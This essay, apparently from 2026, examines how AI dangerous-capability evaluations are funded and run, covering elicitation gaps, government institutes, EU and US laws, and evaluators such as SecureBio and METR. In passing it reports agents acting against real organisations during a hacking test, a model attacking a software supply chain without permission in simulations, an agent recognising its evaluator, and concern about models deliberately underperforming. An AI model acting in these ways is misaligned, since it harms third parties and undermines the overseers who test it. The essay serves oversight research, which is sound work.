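- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation and raised the score on one set from 5 percent to 100 percent.

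These cases are hand-picked, so they do not show how large the elicitation gap usually is. Meta's model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, although Meta's tests had been too weak to establish that. But the RE-Bench case suggests that commercial skill does not automatically reach safety tests. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to know how to get good research work out of Claude, yet it scored its next model, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24, a gain of 0.03, while METR's elicitation had added 0.30 to the older model's score.

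Weak elicitation is acceptable if a model is so far below the danger threshold that stronger elicitation could not bring it there. But the developer has to know roughly how much stronger elicitation would add, and a rise from 5 to 100 percent suggests that some developers did not know this.

### Tests with and without safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that most companies reported dangerous-capability tests from either before or after they added safeguards, but not both. OpenAI reported both for its o1 model. Anthropic reported results for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused requests, but not for the finished models. Google reported results only for the finished version of Gemini 1.5.

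Testing a model without its safeguards indicates what an attacker could do after getting around them or stealing the model's weights, while testing it with them indicates whether they work. To illustrate why both matter, Bowen and colleagues tested models on harmless-looking questions about chemistry that could be relevant to weapons, then reworded the questions as openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got 70 to 75 percent of the original questions right, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15 percent. The exercise was a demonstration rather than a risk assessment, because it used only public models and arbitrary thresholds.

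An argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability should rest on tests of the version without safeguards, because a refusal can look like ignorance. GPT-Rosalind-6, for example, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but differs in what it will answer. Infobae reports that Astra refused 29.2 percent of a set of questions about biological risk, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 percent. When OpenAI took each model's most common answer over 32 attempts, Astra was right 63.3 percent of the time and GPT-Rosalind-6 78.3 percent. Astra's score alone would have understated what the shared weights can do by at least 15 percentage points.

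OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. For GPT-Rosalind-6, the score is 85.0 percent, above the 80 percent mark for High capability. This method probably overstates what the model knows, which is the safer mistake, but it cannot correct for deliberately vague answers given in place of open refusals.

### What the 2026 reports have fixed

OpenAI and Anthropic now regularly test helpful-only models, which are versions not trained to refuse. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 gave results for both the helpful-only and finished versions in a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself. The helpful-only version fell well short of the ability needed, and the finished version refused. The complaint from Bowen and colleagues no longer applies to tests like this one.

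OpenAI has also become much clearer about what its scores mean. For GPT-6 Astra, it consulted 14 outside experts and then published the score that would indicate danger on each of three new tests of Critical-level biology.

| Test | Danger mark | GPT-6 Astra | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how mutations change a protein's function | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Ranking how well certain bat coronaviruses enter mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
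| Predicting mutations in viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

OpenAI admits that it found these marks difficult to set. Outsiders could reasonably disagree with them, but having stated marks to dispute is an improvement. The helpful-only version did worse than the standard one on the first test, so removing refusals does not always bring out a model's best performance.

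Other changes address the 2025 review quite directly. OpenAI explained that it rated GPT-5.6 below Critical for cybersecurity because the models could not carry out complete attacks on well-protected targets on their own. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, separates the tests that contributed to each rating from those included only for information. The company also allows more attempts. On a reverse-engineering test, for example, it counts the best of four.

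*Section 2*, an online summary of the safety evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 that puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall judgements of risk, which the company sets out in regular Risk Reports. This is sensible when several tests disagree, but an overall judgement is harder for an outsider to check than a missed threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 still notes that the model does not go beyond the company's more capable ones. The 2025 review had objected to this kind of comparison, which is reassuring only if the more capable models are safe enough.

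The next table compares the system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2026.

| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | A cap on 869 hacking tasks, with success plotted against tokens used; up to 64 subagents in the browser attack | One million tokens on a test of RNA design |
| Tools | Codex, web access and debuggers in the browser attack; Python and specialised biology models for predicting viral mutations | A GPU and two hours of tool use in the RNA test |
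| Changes to training | Helpful-only version; the earlier GPT-Rosalind-5.5 also had extra training in biology | Helpful-only version |
| Strength of the claim | Low scores on a Critical biology test "may indicate limited Critical capabilities" | The model cannot replace the rare expertise needed for new weapons, based mainly on the judgement of a few experts |

Companies' efforts are very uneven. Anthropic's RNA test was part of its case that Mythos 5.1 could not replace top weapons experts. The model's budget of a million tokens cost at most about $50 at the time, while the human participants each had two to three hours, worth several hundred dollars at a research scientist's wage. The model had not clearly reached the top of the scale, so a larger budget might have raised its score. Two months later, Anthropic ran 1,000 agents for eight days to demonstrate its next product. Anthropic's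 conclusion about Mythos 5.1 is still probably correct, because it depended more on experts who worked with the model, but only three of them assessed its help with chemical weapons.

OpenAI has a similar problem with its strongest product. In *GPT 5.5*, his April 2026 review of another OpenAI system card, Mowshowitz noted that GPT-5.5-Pro is the same model as GPT-5.5 with far more computing power, and that OpenAI tested Pro separately only where it thought the difference mattered. He considered this acceptable in most cases, but doubted that the tests would have caught a new dangerous ability. He relied instead on his general impression that the model was not close to one.

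Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, with a more exploratory approach to misalignment. The company revised its own Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the main changes were new capability levels that trigger an assessment before a model reaches the critical level, and stricter security for misuse risks. Earlier assessment gives testers more time, but neither change requires them to try harder to draw out a model's abilities.

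OpenAI comes closest to presenting its results as a ceiling. In its August 2026 report on an updated GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". Reasoning effort is only one setting, so the results do not bound what the model could do with better tools, further training or many agents working together. The browser attack described in Astra's card used two of these. It would be more accurate to call the results the highest scores OpenAI recorded.

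### Who benefits when methods stay secret

If a company discovers a better way to elicit a model's biological skills and keeps it secret, its own safety staff and customers can still benefit. Outsiders see at most the resulting score, so they cannot apply the method to other models or judge whether a low score reflects a weak attempt to elicit those skills.

*STREAM* is a framework for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent company reports with the framework and found that detailed lists of elicitation conditions were among the less developed items in all of them. Some secrecy is justified. OpenAI withheld the name of the browser and the details of Astra's attack because users might not yet have a fix. Publishing a token budget or the number of failed attempts seems much less likely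 to help an attacker.

Outsiders can get some of this knowledge through companies' products. OpenAI attacked the browser with standard Codex, so a paying outsider could use much the same scaffold without learning any secrets. The outsider would still lack the helpful-only model and, more importantly, the record of what OpenAI tried and abandoned. Arguing that a model is unable to do something requires that record as evidence of effort.

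### The first three premises of the saturation argument

The first premise, that buyers want to know what models can do, is clearly true of AI companies. They even want to know about abilities they would never sell. For example, to prepare for models that might reach the Critical level in biology, OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists, partly to decide what to test.

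There is strong evidence that money and staff follow this demand for products, but weaker evidence for safety tests. In its 2024 call, Anthropic offered to pay outside groups to develop evaluations because demand was outpacing supply. It wanted better tools and methods as well as tests, including trials in which thousands of people would attempt tasks with or without a model's help. Its willingness to pay for methodology fits the saturation argument. But Anthropic was a rich buyer and still had trouble finding enough good work to buy, which suggests that researchers were scarcer than money. The call is now two years old, and system cards give little information about how the companies divide their budgets today.

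The third premise, that buyers pay for the work inability arguments require, holds best in cybersecurity and AI research, where companies profit from the same abilities that worry safety researchers. But OpenAI has conceded that its best models have dangerous hacking abilities and has given one a High rating for self-improvement, so commercial elicitation in these areas has mostly ended inability arguments. In biology, commercial work supports these arguments only partly, since drug companies pay for general skill but not for the steps specific to a weapon. Product work contributes very little on sabotage, where a model may have its own reasons to fail.

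## What governments fund and require

A government institute that tests AI models has no product to sell, so it can fund work that companies have little reason to do, such as tests for sabotage or research on how far a score understates a model's ability. Governments also create demand when they legally require companies to evaluate their models or hire someone else to do it. Institute funding and legal requirements both count as demand in the saturation argument, but they lead to different purchases because an institute with its own budget chooses the questions it wants answered, while a company under a legal duty only has to satisfy the regulator.

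### Britain's money

AISI has more money than any other government body that tests advanced models. Mint puts its budget at about £66 million a year. That roughly matches the government's 2025 spending plans, which gave AISI £240 million of a £2 billion AI package, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reports that the package covers 2026-27 to 2029-30, so AISI's share averages £60 million a year.

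In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not specify how many years this money covers, but gives a three-year term for a smaller grant to an institute that studies AI's economic effects. If the £120 million covers the last three years of the existing package, AISI will have a little over £100 million a year. The British case therefore fits the second premise of the saturation argument, that money follows demand.

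Most of the Budget's other money for AI security pays for protection against attacks. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the British technology trade association techUK, puts the total at more than £415 million, including £165 million for biosecurity and £70 million for a centre to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £40 million for a unit to investigate rogue AI agents.

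Commercial testing firms received less government support. The government has a roadmap for building a market in third-party AI assurance, but techUK, which has an interest as a named partner in the roadmap, points out that the plan has no dedicated funding. A procurement scheme for British companies now covers assurance, which may bring testing firms some contracts.

### Method and test results at AISI

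AISI lists 41 posts on its website from February to late October 2026. Judging by their titles and summaries, about 13 are mainly about measurement methods, and about 11 report tests of particular models or introduce new benchmarks. The other 17 cover safeguards, partnerships, incidents and other subjects.

The posts on method cover token budgets, a tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did during a long run, and a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough. In one experiment, AISI found that an agent in an isolated test environment could identify AISI by name and infer who one of its human operators was. The test results cover the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and simulations in which GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models.

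This count is a crude guide to how AISI spends its money. A post may take anywhere from a week's work to a year's, and some posts belong in both groups. AISI also tests models for the companies that make them, so testing probably takes up a larger share of its staff's time than of its website posts. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found.

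Still, 13 posts in nine months are hard to reconcile with the claim that buyers do not pay for evaluation methodology. In 2024, AISI also published a template for inability arguments about hacking and offered a bounty for new evaluations and scaffolds. In 2025, it released a protocol for elicitation experiments. The third premise of the saturation argument, that buyers pay for what inability arguments need, is more accurate for AISI than for AI companies.

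The support is weaker if methodology means only elicitation. Only two of the 13 posts set out to measure how much more a model can do when the evaluator tries harder, and both are about token budgets. Much of the work is software and engineering advice, and one post describes how AISI tightened its own security after agents in a hacking test acted against real people and organisations.

AISI's grants to outsiders also go mostly to work other than evaluation. A £27 million fund that it runs with partners supports 60 projects in alignment research, which aims to make models behave as intended. An outside researcher in evaluation methodology can probably expect more help from AISI's publications and free tools than from its grants.

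### CAISSI's small budget and halted reports

Congress gives CAISSI $10 million a year. AP's November 2026 news story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts that at about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer puts CAISSI's total for this year closer to $15 million, because it also has a $10 million government loan spread over two years. By that figure, AISI has almost six times as much money. It also has more than three times as many staff.

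CAISSI is a counterexample to the idea that funding follows demand. OpenAI has asked the government to give CAISSI more resources. In June 2026 a House of Representatives committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish CAISSI in law. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which Congress would still have to appropriate. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISSI could hire, so even with a larger budget it might not be able to hire many more evaluators.

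CAISSI has also lacked stable leadership. In April the White House removed the new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of CAISSI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now also its acting director. CAISSI still has strong technical staff, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI.

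In the first half of June 2026, the Trump administration told CAISSI to stop publishing its assessments of models. The Wall Street Journal article *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reprinted in Hindustan Times, links the instruction to an executive order on AI testing that the president had signed the week before. CAISSI kept testing models internally, and on July 23 it did still publish a joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. But in November, AP was still reporting that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research.

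A Chinese model was probably the exception because the president's AI Action Plan directs CAISSI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models. Its best-known earlier report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), was one of these. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models led on almost all of them, and the Commerce Secretary presented the report as proof that American AI dominates. An evaluator needs to treat both sides' models equally to find out which country is ahead, but doesn't need to bring either side's models to their capability ceiling.

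NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came closer to measuring the most a model can do. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the two institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards and gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, with a limit of 100 million tokens.

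Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps and finished all 32 in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, ten attempts would all fail about 35 percent of the time.

The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. It never gained full control of the target, while the leading American models did so on 20. Because Kimi K3's weights are public, even this result only weakly supports the argument that the model is incapable of serious harm.

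Both of these reports are test results. NIST has also published some work on method, including draft guidance on automated benchmarks in January 2026, but outsiders learn how CAISI runs its own tests mainly from its reports. So since June, most of CAISI's $10 million has paid for knowledge that stays inside the government, though the neglectedness formula still includes all of that money.

### A pass mark that nobody outside has seen

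The executive order of June 2, 2026 asks companies to give the government their advanced models for testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* describes the arrangement as voluntary and reports that the White House had a testing framework ready by early August but did not say publicly what was in it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them.

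In practice, companies have not always been free to ignore the government. In June the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and officials approved the first customers one by one. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, the journalist Hashim called this a de facto licensing regime. He welcomed it but pointed out that the government had no defined standard for when a model is safe to release. The administration also forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model a few days earlier, but Transformer concludes that its evaluations had little influence on the decision.

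A company in OpenAI's position badly wants approval but cannot tell what evidence would earn it. It might do more elicitation to be safe, or it might lobby instead. Outsiders cannot tell whether an approved model has been through strong or weak tests. METR needs one or two weeks to run its own tests, so the 30-day limit is long enough for an existing set of tasks but leaves little time to fine-tune the model or have a second team check the elicitation.

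### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but it also has many other jobs, such as promoting the use of AI, and only one of its units deals with AI safety. The Commission planned to buy much of its technical expertise. Its 2025 call for bids offered up to €9.08 million, which is less than two months of AISI's current budget. Five of the six lots covered types of risk, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the sixth was for software to test agents.

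The Commission has legal powers that AISI and CAISI, which depend on voluntary agreements with companies, lack. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and to appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers make it harder for a company to keep a model away from outside testers, but the Commission still needs skilled evaluators to recognise a weak test when a company submits one.

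### What each law asks of an evaluation

Among general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act has its strictest rules for those with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is in this group. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models but lets them do all of the work themselves. The evaluations must use standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must include adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave.

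The code of practice that accompanies the Act is more demanding. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show they comply with the Act. They promise elicitation that is at least state of the art, guards against deliberate underperformance and matches what the relevant attackers could achieve. The methods listed in the code include extra computing power, scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning.

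Signatories of the code also promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company searched properly and could not find a qualified evaluator. The Act itself does not require outside assessment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it must show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

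California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, checks models against them and uses outside evaluators. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. An earlier draft of the bill required independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement.

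A developer whose framework promised little elicitation could therefore do little and still comply with SB 53. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might apply to a company that described its tests as thorough when it knew they were weak. But it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law. It requires developers to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but faster reporting does not improve elicitation.

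Illinois went further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits will start in 2028. Auditors would have a decent chance of catching weak elicitation if they read transcripts, asked what the company tried and reran some of the tasks. Checking only that a company followed its own framework would let through any weak test that the framework allowed.

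| Law or code | What it asks of testing | Outside assessment | Could a company comply with weak elicitation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing | Optional | Possibly, since the Act does not spell out what this means for elicitation |
| EU code of practice | State-of-the-art elicitation that matches likely attackers | Required of signatories, with two exceptions | No, but the Commission would have to notice |
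| California SB 53 | Whatever the company's published framework promises | Optional, but the company must disclose it | Yes, if the framework promises little |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Optional | Yes, for the same reason |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as California | Annual audit from 2028 | It depends on what the auditor examines |

Congress may eventually set up a national system of audits. In mid-2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, under which CAISSI would license and oversee "independent verification organisations", private bodies that audit models. As Transformer describes the draft, companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. California's SB 813, as its sponsor introduced it in 2025, would have let a developer use a certificate from an approved private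 body as a defence against some injury lawsuits.

### Whether legal duties buy knowledge or certificates

If more legislatures require audits, the market may supply the evaluators without help from charities. Companies would need audits every year, so testing firms could hire and train people with some confidence that the work will continue. AP notes that AI companies can currently limit independent evaluators' access or choose not to use them at all. A law could at least require companies to use them, and evaluators with a steady income from audits might spend some of it on better methods.

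But the market would be small. The American laws cover only companies with large revenues and very large models, perhaps ten companies in all. If each paid $2 million a year for its audit (an invented figure), the total would be $20 million, less than a quarter of AISI's current budget. One method of measuring would also be enough for all ten audits if the auditors accepted it, so requiring the audits does not create demand for ten new methods.

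A bigger problem is that, under most proposals, a company would choose and pay its own auditor. Strong elicitation costs more and makes an unwelcome result more likely, so a company that wants only a certificate would prefer an auditor who does the legal minimum. More careful auditors would lose business unless the regulator assigned auditors to companies or repeated some of the auditors' tests. Without such measures, more spending would produce more certificates but leave people little better informed.

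AP compares AI testing with car safety, where federal researchers crash the cars themselves, publish the data and set national standards. A carmaker therefore cannot improve its result by finding a tester with an easier test. AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent to these standards. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told AP that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even for tasks as simple as booking a flight.

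A useful standard for testing dangerous capabilities would have to specify details such as the token budget, the number of attempts, the model version and how hard testers must try before concluding that a model can't do a task. Whoever writes it has to know how much each of these changes the result, which is a question for evaluation methodology. An audit firm has little reason to pay for that research because its rivals could use the findings for free. AISI's new money covers technical standards, so the British government is paying for part of this work.

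The EU code ties signatories' duties to the state of the art, so a published improvement in elicitation could raise what they must do without new legislation. But if the best methods stay secret inside companies, the Commission will find it hard to argue that anyone has fallen short of them.

The code's exception for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator also weakens the case for leaving supply to the market. Normally a shortage of evaluators would raise their fees and draw more people into the work. Under the code, a shortage lets the company release its model without an outside test, so part of the demand disappears. If a donor helped establish a competent team in a subject that has few, such as sabotage, companies would find it harder to claim the exception.

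## What independent evaluators and evaluation startups supply

Third-party evaluators of AI models raised a lot of money in 2026. METR announced in August that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months. It received $13.6 million in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026). Vals AI, a startup that compares how well models do professional work, also raised $40 million in August and grew from eight employees to roughly 30 over the year. The second premise of the saturation argument, that money follows demand, therefore looks much stronger for these evaluators than for CAISI.

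### Money has grown faster than staff

Other evaluators have grown too. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and runs benchmarks, received a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, up from $8.5 million in April 2025, according to its *Support us* page. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, tripled the size of its AI team in 2025. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which studies how outsiders should audit AI companies, had raised $7.5 million by its launch. The Decoder reports that it wanted $13 million to cover a staff of 14.

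METR's $71 million in commitments probably overstates the jump, because a commitment can cover several years. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of donors who fund large projects together. That award was larger than all the contributions METR received in 2024, so at least part of it presumably arrived later. If donors pay the $71 million over three years, METR will receive about $24 million a year, less than twice what it received in contributions in 2024.

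METR's staff has grown more slowly than its commitments. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reported that it had 20 employees in March 2024, and CNBC counted fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026. The whole field is still small. Andrew Freedman told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside checks on AI companies.

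Growth on this scale probably lowers the value of a donor's next dollar, but that may matter less than what the new money buys.

### What each organisation supplies

Vals AI sells product comparisons. It tests models on complex tasks in law, finance and software development, and the models' developers pay for the testing, according to Inc. Russia. Businesses use the scores to choose a model.

Irregular, a commercial firm, tests how well AI models can hack. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded on 59 percent of attempts at a set of long attack scenarios, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. SecureBio runs comparable tests in biology. METR tests how well models work on their own and publishes research on how to measure that. More recently, it has also assessed the risks inside AI companies.

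| Organisation | Main product | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Vals AI | Product comparisons | Model developers, with venture capital behind the company |
| Irregular | Tests of hacking ability | Commercial clients |
| SecureBio | Tests of biology skills and safeguards | Some developers and the European Commission, among others |
| METR | Tests of autonomous work, risk assessments and method | Donors; AI companies give free access to models |
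| Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture | Checks on Anthropic's safeguards and its models' behaviour | Anthropic |
| AVERI | Research on audits | Donors |

Irregular's result needs little methodology to support it, because it records successes. An inability argument needs a carefully documented failure, and evaluators have less to gain from producing one, since spending another month confirming that a model still fails attracts little attention. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that journalists, founders and social media all reward dramatic findings about what a new model can do. He thinks developers like these findings too, because a slightly frightening result also advertises a powerful model.

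### Tests that customers will pay for

Leicht separates assurance from safety evaluation. Assurance covers a fairly narrow set of abilities and risks that matter to a business in the near term, such as whether a model makes expensive mistakes, and customers pay for it without government help. Safety evaluation depends on policy, either through rules that attach consequences to the results or through grants and state contracts that keep the evaluators in business. A bank that wants a chatbot for its customers has no reason to pay for a test of whether the chatbot could help make a pathogen, since the harm would fall mostly on other people.

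The distinction has become less clear since Leicht wrote. Vals also tests models on cybersecurity and biosecurity, and has started a testing programme for US federal agencies. Irregular has built a business on testing for dangerous capabilities. But the private customers for such tests are mostly a few AI developers that have to convince governments and the public that their models are safe, so Leicht still seems right that much of this demand comes from politics.

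A harsher critique, *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, argues that safety evaluations only make sense alongside regulations that do not exist, and that working on evaluations takes effort away from getting those regulations passed. It quotes Apollo Research's plan, which assumed that the law would require both independent audits and action after a worrying result. The assumption about audits is starting to come true, with audits due in Illinois from 2028 and two new Californian laws on private verification bodies, but the one about required action mostly is not, at least in the US.

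Selling assurance has also been difficult. In *Why eval startups fail*, Thomas Liao (2025) wrote that he had seen startups try to sell evaluations in every wave of generative AI, but had not seen one succeed outside the safety niche. His main reason is that capable customers build their own tests. A software developer who understands what a 10 percent gain on a mathematics benchmark means, and the test conditions behind it, could nearly run the benchmark alone. Developers without that knowledge want a finished product and have no use for a table of scores.

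Liao gives two further reasons. People who are good at evaluation can earn more and have more influence in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a product. For instance, three researchers who had tested agents at Epoch AI left to start a company that makes post-training tools. AI companies also tune their models to any public test that buyers care about, which eventually makes the test useless.

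Sales figures from the time support him. The Information reported in 2025 that Weave, a testing tool from the software company Weights & Biases, made up only 2 percent of the company's $50 million in annualized revenue, or about $1 million. Other startups selling evaluation software also had modest revenue.

Vals had eight times as much revenue in 2026 as in 2025, which looks like a counterexample, but the company avoided the problems Liao describes. It charges model developers, who are the most capable customers, and keeps its tasks secret so that nobody can train on them. These developers could write their own law exam for a model, but they can't produce a score that other people will believe. The company's co-founder, Rayan Krishnan, compares the arrangement to students paying the College Board to sit the SAT. He adds that the results help developers find weaknesses, so they are buying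 some knowledge as well as credibility. The $40 million from investors is weaker evidence of demand than the revenue, because it reflects what they expect customers to pay later.

Liao's argument gives a donor reasons both for and against funding more evaluation work. If capable companies build their own tests, counts of evaluation startups leave out a great deal of evaluation work. But the companies have little reason to share it, so outsiders cannot use most of it.

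### Why no buyer pays the full value of a method

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can stop people who have not paid from using it. A published elicitation technique fits this definition well.

Suppose a study of how to set token budgets for hacking tests would cost $3 million and be worth $1 million to each of ten developers and testing firms (the figures are invented). The study is worth $10 million in total, so someone should do it. But no single firm will spend $3 million to gain $1 million, and each would prefer that another firm paid. A firm that valued the study at $4 million might pay for it and keep the results to itself, and the other nine would then get nothing.

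Test tasks are different because they lose value once developers have seen them. SecureBio therefore keeps one set of tasks that it shares with nobody and regularly compares models' scores on that set with their scores on the rest, to see whether any tasks have leaked. It gives developers only summary statistics, so they cannot tell which tasks their model failed, and it forbids them to train on any part of its tests. The owner of a private test can charge for each use, as Vals does, but anyone can use a technique once someone has described it. A market will therefore tend to produce plenty of tests and too few techniques, even when the techniques are worth more.

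Some organisations do publish their methods, but this fits the theory because their money comes from donors and governments, the usual funders of public goods. METR has published guidelines on elicitation and keeps its time-horizon page up to date, and donors pay for that work. METR's *Why donate?* page describes independent funding as crucial to its freedom to pursue the most promising research. Taxpayers fund AISI, which released a free playbook on the engineering side of evaluation. An international network of government institutes has also finished its first guidance on good practice, intended partly for third-party evaluators.

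The European Commission also pays for some work on evaluation methods. A consortium that includes SecureBio won the part of its 2025 tender that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Over three years, SecureBio will supply existing tests and write new ones. It will also check the tests' quality and have human experts take them for comparison. The contract is probably small. An equal split of the tender's €9.08 million maximum among its six parts would give this one about €1.5 million, shared among at least six organisations.

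Private companies are the better test of the theory, and a few of them publish methods as well. Anthropic publishes its guide to evaluating agents for free, and it can recover the cost because customers who build better software on Claude buy more of it. Irregular, a testing firm, has run experiments on elicitation with AISI, which probably helps it win clients. Competitors can also share the cost. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, published its members' practices for outside testing in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025).

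The market does supply some evaluation methodology, because companies publish methods when doing so helps them sell something else. This encourages them to explain how to test a coding agent, but gives them little reason to study how far their own safety tests understate what their models can do.

### Four business days with Astra

The Frontier Model Forum's report describes outside assessments as a way to confirm a company's safety claims, add independent methods and fill gaps in its expertise. How much they can confirm depends on the time and access the company allows.

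Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, named after the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group behind it. It covers whether an evaluator has enough access and resources, conflicts of interest, the evaluator's control over its methods and conclusions, openness about how it got its results, and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, applies it by asking for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training. If SecureBio thinks its access was inadequate, it says so in its public report. It asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money from others, but never accepts money that depends on the result. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information from a report, but not unfavourable findings.

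AEF-1 also notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up with four. Evaluators wrote the standard and want more time, so 20 days may be generous. But four days is less than METR needs just to run its established tasks, and it leaves almost no time to try different kinds of elicitation.

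SecureBio's case is not unusual. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and he expects the problem to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, blamed companies' bargaining power, which he said lets them almost dictate terms. He said this will change only if the law requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be.

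The version of the model that evaluators get matters as much as the number of days they have to test it. When SecureBio (2026) tested GPT-5.5 over eight days in April, OpenAI switched off the model's outer filters, but the model itself could still refuse. On a test of the steps in a protein-design project, it refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little about its ability. Three experts also spent about 22 hours questioning the model by hand, but they did not systematically check whether a determined user could get past its refusals.

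OpenAI gave SecureBio two versions of its next flagship model, the one it planned to launch and a helpful-only one. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model could get around the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. The launch version refused the task, while the helpful-only version got the highest score SecureBio had recorded. More funding would not have revealed this ability if OpenAI had supplied only the launch version. OpenAI also suggested ways to elicit the model's full abilities, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

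Conditions improved again in the autumn. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio had 15 weekdays between receiving access on October 26 and delivering its final report on November 13, though it received the updated launch candidates only in the last week. SecureBio found that an early version with the outer filters off rarely refused to help with evading DNA checks. It told OpenAI, which responded by supplying a new version that refused every such request. Versions with all safeguards in place had refused throughout, so customers may never have been able to exploit the weakness.

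### What METR gets without paying

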